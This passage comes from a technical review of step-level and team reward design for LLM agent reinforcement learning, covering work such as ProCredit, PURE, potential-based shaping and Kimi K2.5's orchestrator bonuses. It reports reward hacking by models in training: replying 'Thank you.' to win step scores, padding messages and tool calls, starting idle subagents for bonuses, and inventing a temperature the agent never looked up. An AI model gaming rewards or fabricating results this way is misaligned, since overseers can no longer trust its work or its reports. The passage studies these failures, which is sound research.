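The agents couldn't choose their tasks, but they may have come to favour regression because each score was compared with the average for the whole batch. Suppose the coach prefers regression, and so gives a good and a poor piece of work 7 and 5 on regression but 6 and 4 on classification. Compared with the batch average of 5.5, the good work gets +1.5 on regression and +0.5 on classification, while the poor work gets −0.5 and −1.5. Training therefore reinforces good regression work three times as strongly as good classification work, and penalises poor classification work three times as strongly as poor regression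 work. Comparing each score with the average for its own kind of task would give +1 and −1 in both cases, which would remove the bias.

There are also reasons to doubt the paper's explanation. The team succeeded more often at regression before any training, so some of the extra points may have been deserved. The analyst's gap narrowed while the data engineer's grew. Successful classification attempts fell from nine to seven, which could easily be chance.

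The paper compares MAPPA only with the untrained team, not with a version trained on outcome-only rewards, so the gains may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from scoring every action. When the coach scored the last agent's final action, it was given the correct answer or the measured quality of the predictions, and on DSBench its instructions capped the score when the predictions were poor. Some of what the team learned may have come from that final score.

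### Rewarding complete tool use

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, did train an outcome-based version for comparison. At Tencent, they split a question-answering agent into a planner, which searches the web and runs code, and a summariser, which writes the answer. Their method, RLTR, rewards the planner for gathering everything the answer requires. A language model judges several times whether the tool calls are complete, and the reward is the share of "yes" judgements minus penalties for repeated or invalid calls. A run in the wrong format gets −1. The reward covers the whole planning stage, so it is more detailed than a score for the final answer but less so than MAPPA's.

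In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up Beijing's temperature, invents a plausible one for Shanghai and calculates the difference. A model that judged the final answer accepted it, but a model that judged the tool calls detected the missing lookup for Shanghai. On 925 runs that people had labelled, verdicts on the tool calls agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for verdicts on the final answer.

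The next table gives accuracy on 855 factual questions in Chinese with known answers. In the first row, the planner and summariser were trained together, and the reinforcement learning used a language model's verdict on the final answer. In the second row, only the planner was trained.

| Method | 1.7 billion weights: imitation, then reinforcement learning | 8 billion weights: imitation, then reinforcement learning |
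|---|---|---|
| Joint training, reward for the final answer | 37.1% → 40.0% | 41.4% → 45.2% |
| Planner only, reward for complete tool use | 39.4% → 45.6% | 44.4% → 51.6% |

RLTR finished about 6 points ahead with both models. Training the planner separately had already given it a lead of 2 to 3 points before reinforcement learning began, so the new reward can explain only part of the difference. But accuracy also rose more during reinforcement learning with RLTR (6 to 7 points) than with the other reward (3 to 4 points).

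The paper's larger headline gain, 8% to 12%, is for the completeness of the tool calls, which is also what the reward measured. A larger Qwen model judged the test, but it used the same criterion as the Qwen model that supplied the rewards. The factual questions are better evidence because they have an independent answer key. They don't show that a reward for tool use would beat a reliable check of the final answer, since in this experiment a language model judged both the tool use and the final answer.

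### Rerunning the final checks after every turn

One of the most careful comparisons with a reliable outcome reward appeared in September 2026. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained single agents to carry out tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps called AppWorld. A set of automatic checks decides whether the agent has completed a task. The researchers simply ran those checks after every turn and rewarded the change in the share that passed:

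reward for a turn = 0.5 × (share passing after the turn − share passing before it)

Chen and colleagues used the same idea when they rewarded their coding team for passing more tests in each round. It also resembles Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress, except that theirs is based on the agent's chance of success rather than on what the agent has completed.

Suppose a user wants to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and turn off two others, called Gym and Work. There are three checks, so each one passed earns 0.167. Attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task finished. Attempt B moves the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym but leaves Work on. Attempt C makes all three changes.

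| Attempt | Outcome reward | Total with progress | Advantage of the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −0.78 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| C | 1 | 1.50 | +1.13 |

With an outcome reward alone, A and B would have the same advantage. ProCredit also adjusts the credit within each attempt by adding up the rewards from each turn onwards and subtracting the average over all the turns in the group. The final advantages for B's four turns are:

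| Turn in attempt B | Rewards from this turn onwards | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Read the list | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| Turn off Gym | 0.17 | −0.85 |
| Declare the task finished | 0 | −1.02 |

All four turns become less probable because the attempt failed, but the probability of the premature declaration falls the most. Reading the list passes no check itself, but it gets the same credit as moving the alarm because the same progress is still to come when each turn begins.

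Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks and repeated each training run three times. The table gives the average share of tasks completed. The "best outcome-only method" in each column is the strongest of four, including GRPO and DAPO.

| Method | Familiar apps: 4B | 9B | 35B | Some unfamiliar apps: 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% | 46.5% | 60.8% | 66.7% |
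| Best outcome-only method | 67.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 49.1% | 63.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO with final progress added to each attempt's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 47.8% | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| ProCredit | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 53.0% | 63.9% | 68.1% |

ProCredit had the highest average in every column, but its lead over the best outcome-only method shrank from about 4 points with the smallest model to between 0.2 and 1.4 with the largest. The researchers point out that larger models fail less often, which leaves less for progress rewards to improve. They expect the benefit to return on harder tasks.

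The method in the third row of the table adds an attempt's final progress to its score. A model can then learn from failures, because B scores higher than A. In ProCredit's training, attempts differed in final progress in 55% of the groups where every attempt failed with the smallest model, and in 39% with the middle one. Yet this change alone didn't reliably improve on GRPO. Gains were consistent only when the turn that made the progress received the credit, so for these tasks the position of the reward within a run mattered more than the extra information about failed runs.

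The discount factor mattered even more. When Ma and colleagues discounted later rewards by 5% per turn, ProCredit's score fell by about 3 points with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 13 with the largest. Discounting taught the models to finish in fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on harder tasks that needed more turns.

ProCredit depends on checks that make sense before a task is finished. Program tests often do, as do checks of a database or calendar. If a task has only one check, or every check passes on the last turn, the rewards can't distinguish one turn from another.

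### Which steps get the reward

Other experiments from late 2026 suggest that a step reward helps only if it goes to the right step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several mixtures of whole-run and step credit on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The success rate was 85.9% with whole-run credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone and 93.1% with an equal mixture. Adjusting the mixture according to an estimate of each step's importance raised the rate to 96.9%, but shuffling those estimates among the steps lowered it to 88.5%.

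*AttnSR* (2026) likewise attributes its gains to how it distributes rewards among steps rather than to their total. It estimates a step's relevance from how much the model attends to it, directly or indirectly, when writing the final response. For agents that work with images, *ViStep-RL* (2026) compared a reward for the change in progress with a reward for the current level of progress at every step. The success rate was 25.8% when rewarding the change and 22.6% when rewarding the level, because the latter rewards the agent again for progress it has already made.

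An existing model can sometimes score steps without special training. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked such a model one yes-or-no question about each step and used the probability of its answer as the reward. This raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO by more than 20 points on ALFWorld and more than 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent also learned in far fewer iterations.

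How much a step reward helps can also depend on model size, as ProCredit's shrinking lead suggests. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes earlier experiments on tool-using agents in which smaller models benefited from rewards that changed in stages, while larger models learned faster from simpler step rewards.

Nearly all of these late-2026 results are for single agents, and some researchers still prefer a shared reward for teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage, with no individual credit, and lets the team learn its own roles and hierarchy. To support this approach, the paper cites experiments on the video game StarCraft in which agents that shared one set of weights and learned only from the team's reward did as well as agents trained with more elaborate ways of dividing credit.

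## How do intermediate rewards go wrong?

Suppose a team earns 0.1 for each step that looks sound and 1 for completing the task. One policy takes four such steps and succeeds 80% of the time, so its average reward is 4 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.2. Another takes twelve such steps and succeeds 30% of the time, so its average reward is 12 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.5. Training on this reward favours the second policy, although it fails more than three times as often.

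The second policy in this example wins even if every step score is accurate, because the bonuses add up and a team can earn more reward by taking more steps. Inaccurate scores cause further problems, as when MAPPA's coach favoured regression tasks and ReSo's reward model overrated one of the agents' base models.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus for each move from s to the next state s′:

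F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. This method is called potential-based shaping. If γ is 1, the bonuses over a run of T moves add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

In the opening example, the potential could be 0.1 times the number of sound steps so far, dropping to 0 when the team submits its result. Each sound step still earns 0.1, but submitting takes away all the bonuses the team has collected.

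| Policy | Step bonuses | Charge at submission | Average reward for success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, 80% success | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Twelve steps, 30% success | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without the deduction at the end, the twelve-step policy would again earn more reward. ProCredit, which rewards an agent for passing more of a task's checks, has no such deduction, so its progress rewards add up to half the final share of checks passed. An agent that always passes two of three checks averages 0.33. An agent that completes the task 20% of the time and otherwise passes no checks averages only 0.30, because each completion earns 1.5 (1 for finishing and 0.5 for progress). The agent that never finishes therefore earns more. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much the user values a partly finished task.

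Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, adding any bonus that doesn't come from a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environments. They traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier reward designs to such bonuses.

### What the theorem doesn't promise

When the discount factor γ is 1, potential-based bonuses have no effect on ordinary GRPO. All attempts at a prompt start from the same state, so the bonuses change every attempt's total reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes that amount.

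The bonuses can help if the training method credits each step based on the rewards from that step onwards. These rewards add up to R − Φ(s), where R is the final reward and s is the state before the step. Suppose the median team's potential is 0.5 after a sound plan and 0.1 after a poor one. After the sound plan, the coder gets +0.5 if the program works and −0.5 if it fails. After the poor plan, the coder gets +0.9 if the program works and −0.1 if it fails. C3 produces a similar pattern by running alternatives, whereas the bonuses require a good estimate of each state's value from the designer.

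Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that store an estimated value for each action. Such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives potential-based bonuses or starts with estimates based on the potential. The bonuses therefore act like better or worse initial estimates, and they help only if the potential is roughly right.

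A language model that scores each message out of ten isn't using a potential, because sending more messages can raise the total score. The designer could instead have the model rate the whole project before and after each message, use the change in rating as the reward, and subtract the final rating at the end. The model's biases would then cancel out of the total, though they could still slow learning. But they cancel only if each state of the project has a single rating. If the model rates a draft 6 when the coder finishes it and 4 when the checker starts reading it, the difference of 2 stays in the total.

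*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training, provided the designer pairs them correctly from one step to the next. It also notes that the theorem identifies which policies are optimal but doesn't predict how a learner will behave with limited training.

### Shaping with several agents

For several agents, the corresponding guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, sets of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based bonuses leave these equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential. Any other bonus can change them in some games. According to *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025),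 the guarantee still holds if only some agents receive bonuses.

A team can have both good and bad equilibria. In the game that Park and colleagues used to motivate MAPoRL, two agents that always collaborate are in equilibrium, but so are two agents that always work alone. Potential-based bonuses preserve both equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will learn.

*ARMS* (2026) gives another condition that preserves the equilibria. The new reward must rank complete runs in the same order as the original, and the environment must be deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. The opening example shows why chance matters. Every successful run scores at least 1.4 and every failed run at most 1.2, so successes always rank above failures, but the worse policy still has the higher average score.

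Even with these guarantees, someone has to find a useful potential. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, call this intractable in complex team environments. They warn that badly chosen bonuses can teach agents to hoard resources or pursue their own subtasks at the team's expense. They instead have a language model write several reward programs, train a team from scratch on each, and keep the program whose team does best on the original task reward. Under this rule, the twelve-step policy would score 0.3 and lose. The method found better rewards in four layouts of a cooperative cooking game, but training a new team for every candidate would take a lot of compute with large language models.

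### Judging a solution by its weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a training method that values a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum of all its step scores. Under this rule, the four-step policy in the opening example would score 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the twelve-step policy 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, because adding sound steps doesn't raise the minimum.

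Let rₜ be the score of step t, n the number of steps and w the position of the worst step. The credit for step t is

min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The worst step and every step before it get the worst score. In one of the paper's training examples, a response has three planning steps followed by six solving steps.

| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit from the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
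| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With a sum, training makes the planning more likely and the solving less likely, so the model learns to plan without attempting the problem. The last column uses the exact formula, but in practice Cheng and colleagues used a smoother version, which made all nine credits negative.

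In one experiment, researchers trained a process reward model on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they assigned credit by summing the rewards for reasoning steps, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When they assigned credit based on the weakest reasoning step instead, training was stable for more than 200 training steps. This method reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as rewarding correct answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

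The next table gives the average accuracy of the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Step scores, with answers for a tenth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

The mixture did best on all three models. But on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of its 5-point lead over correct answers comes from the 40 problems in AMC23, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks is less than 1 point.

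Weakest-step credit also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the process reward model supplied the only reward, the step scores kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model being trained had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The reward model scored these replies highly because it scores each step without access to what follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only step scores.

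A different way of calculating the baseline penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step. Adding known answers helped, but the answer checker had weaknesses too. In one run with doubled step scores, training collapsed within five updates after the checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct.

The experiments trained single models, and the weakest-step rule may work badly for some teams. Suppose the median team's coder writes a faulty program, the checker finds the fault, and the coder fixes it. The worst step is the faulty program. The checker's comment and the repair get no credit because they come later, and the planner gets the same low score as the coder.

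### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a trained scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek said these models can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computing in its large-scale training.

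Later work has answered the first objection best, at least for agents. A message, tool call or turn has a clear beginning and end, so a designer doesn't have to decide where one reasoning step ends and the next begins.

Whether the second objection holds now depends on the task. ProCredit avoids it by rerunning automatic checks after every turn, but a plan or half of an argument can't be checked this way. Setlur and colleagues trained their scorer on the results of many attempted solutions rather than on human labels, and training with it needed far fewer samples. This result counts against DeepSeek's view of automatic labels, though it comes from mathematics problems with known answers.

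The objection about reward hacking still applies to systems that rely on a trained scorer alone. PURE delayed reward hacking from training step 25 to step 270, and adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable in its main runs. MONA removes the incentive to take a step just because it will raise later scores, but it can't help if the scorer overrates the step itself. Running and updating a scorer also takes extra resources. DeepSeek's argument is therefore stronger against replacing the final check with a process reward model than against using both.

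### Useless agents, padded messages and needless tool calls

Agents in a team can also earn bonuses by creating work for one another. Zhang's survey of orchestration describes three such behaviours, but the evidence for each is limited.

| Behaviour | Reward that could encourage it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agents that do nothing useful | A bonus for parallel work | Moonshot describes the behaviour but gives no rate in its account of the reward |
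| Padding messages | A judge's score for each message | Zhang reports it in debate-style systems but gives no measurements |
| Making needless tool calls | A reward for each successful call | Zhang describes the risk and names two methods that guard against it, but gives no rate |

*SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents ran at once and how much time this saved over running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, so more parallel work doesn't always mean faster work. The result doesn't show that a reward was the cause, because uneven subtasks or time spent waiting could have the same effect.

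Most worker calls in SHARP didn't affect whether the final answer was right, though some of them may still have been sensible backups. Tests of single models give firmer evidence that models pad their work. In PURE, a model learned to produce planning steps because those steps scored well.

Averaging the scores for tool calls is a simple way to stop agents from raising their reward just by making more calls. If each valid call earns 0.1, the total is 1.0 for ten calls and 0.2 for two, but the average, which SHARP uses, is 0.1 for both. An agent can still use easy calls to hide a failure. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, one failure in two calls gives an average of 0.5, and eight more easy successes raise it to 0.9. MATPO and Agent Lightning, the methods Zhang names, instead make the reward for a tool call depend on whether the task succeeds.

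### How Moonshot rewarded parallel work

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives an unusually detailed account of a reward for coordination. The agent that splits up the task, called the orchestrator, receives

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term is a bonus for starting subagents, the second rewards the completion of their subtasks, and the third measures the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the first two terms. Zhang describes the first bonus as a reward for real speed gains, but Moonshot labels it an "instantiation reward". An idle subagent would earn that kind of bonus without saving any time.

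Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs much like search results. Moonshot chose this design partly to avoid working out which subagents deserved credit for the result.

Without the first bonus, the orchestrator tended to settle into doing everything alone, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The second bonus is meant to prevent "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully.

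Moonshot doesn't publish enough detail to calculate real rewards, but an invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by ten, r_finish is the share of subtasks they complete, and both weights start at 0.2.

| What the orchestrator does | Quality of the result | Reward with weights of 0.2 | Weights of 0.1 | Weights of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
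| Works alone | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Starts three useful subagents, and all finish | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Starts ten subagents with trivial subtasks, and all finish | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Starts ten subagents with hopeless subtasks, and two finish | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The completion bonus makes hopeless subtasks less attractive but doesn't discourage trivial ones. Ten trivial subtasks earn the most reward at the full weights, but as the weights fall, the three useful subagents come to earn more.

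Moonshot lowers both weights to zero, but unlike with potential-based shaping, the bonuses can change the best policy while they last. If the orchestrator has already learned to start ten trivial subagents, it earns 0.60 in the last column, the same as working alone, so the quality term gives it no reason to stop. Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't disclosed the exact schedule for lowering the weights, and that there is no theory of how to choose one.

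Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in a run, which it defines as

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two equal parts reduces the total to 1 + 15 = 16. Adding ten idle subagents that each take two steps leaves it unchanged. The limit therefore rewards dividing the work well, but neither rewards nor penalizes adding idle agents.

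During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. This is consistent with useful coordination, but it doesn't show what each bonus contributed. Moonshot would have to train orchestrators without one bonus or the other to find out.

Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the same design for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. K2.6 can run up to 300 subagents, compared with 100 for K2.5. Its reward uses the same three measures, and Moonshot again lowers the weights of the two bonuses later in training. The company's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announces the next model, describes an analysis that used more than 20 subagents at once but doesn't discuss the orchestrator's reward.

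### When an agent does its own job well but hurts the team

An agent can earn a high step score without padding its work and still make the result worse. For example, the median team's planner might write a more thorough plan, but one so long that the coder misses the rule for lists of even length. *MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases while rewriting agents' prompts, without changing the models' weights.

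MASPO gives one agent a new prompt and runs the team with both the old and the new version. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the outputs without seeing the correct answers. The new prompt's score on each task is

0.4 × local + 0.4 × next + 0.2 × final

Here "local" is 1 if the agent's own output improves and 0 otherwise. "Next" is the share of the agents immediately after it whose outputs improve, and "final" is 1 if the team's answer improves. A misalignment case is one where "local" is 1 but "next" is less than 1 or "final" is 0. The method saves these cases and shows up to three of them to the model that writes the next prompts, so that it can try to repair the handoff.

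The weights still allow the problem that the method is designed to fix. A prompt that improves only the agent's own output scores 0.4, compared with 0.2 for one that improves only the final answer. Wang and colleagues rely partly on the saved cases to correct this. The definition is also broad, because it counts a final answer that was already right and stays equally good as a failure to improve.

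The researchers tested MASPO on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for every agent. In a team whose agents work one after another, average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 70.4%, compared with 66.6% for the best competing prompt-rewriting method. In a hierarchical team, it rose from 68.3% to 71.1%, compared with 69.0% for the best competing method. About a third of the sequential team's gain came from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 58.1%.

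These benchmarks have answer keys, so the gains don't depend on Gemini's evaluation. They support judging an agent by later results as well as by its own output. But the comparison covers the whole method, including its prompt search, so the saved misalignment cases may account for only part of the improvement.

### Do methods with more reward terms gain less?

Zhang observes that reported gains over a team's own baseline are typically smaller for teams trained with many reward terms, such as SHARP and MALT, than for teams with simpler rewards, such as Dr. MAS and Puppeteer. This may be because each added term gives the agents another score to exploit, while only the final result reflects the correct answer. Zhang presents this as a hypothesis because the methods use different tasks, models and baselines.

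The published figures for SHARP and Dr. MAS give little support for a difference between simple and complex rewards. Their headline improvements are close, at about 14% and 15%, and both shrink to about 5% or 6% under stricter comparisons. The apparent difference could easily come from the choice of baseline.

Other results favor intermediate rewards. In PURE, combining step scores with known answers worked better than using known answers alone on all three models. AT-GRPO, which adds a reward for each agent's own job, also reported large gains, though the extra reward may not explain them. ProCredit's results suggest that where a reward goes may matter more than how many terms it has.

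A fair test would train the same team of agents on the same tasks several times, adding one reward term each time and keeping the computing budget fixed. It would also tune the weights on the reward terms with equal care in each version. According to Zhang, people set these weights by hand in every mixed reward the survey collected, so a useful term with a badly chosen weight could look harmful.
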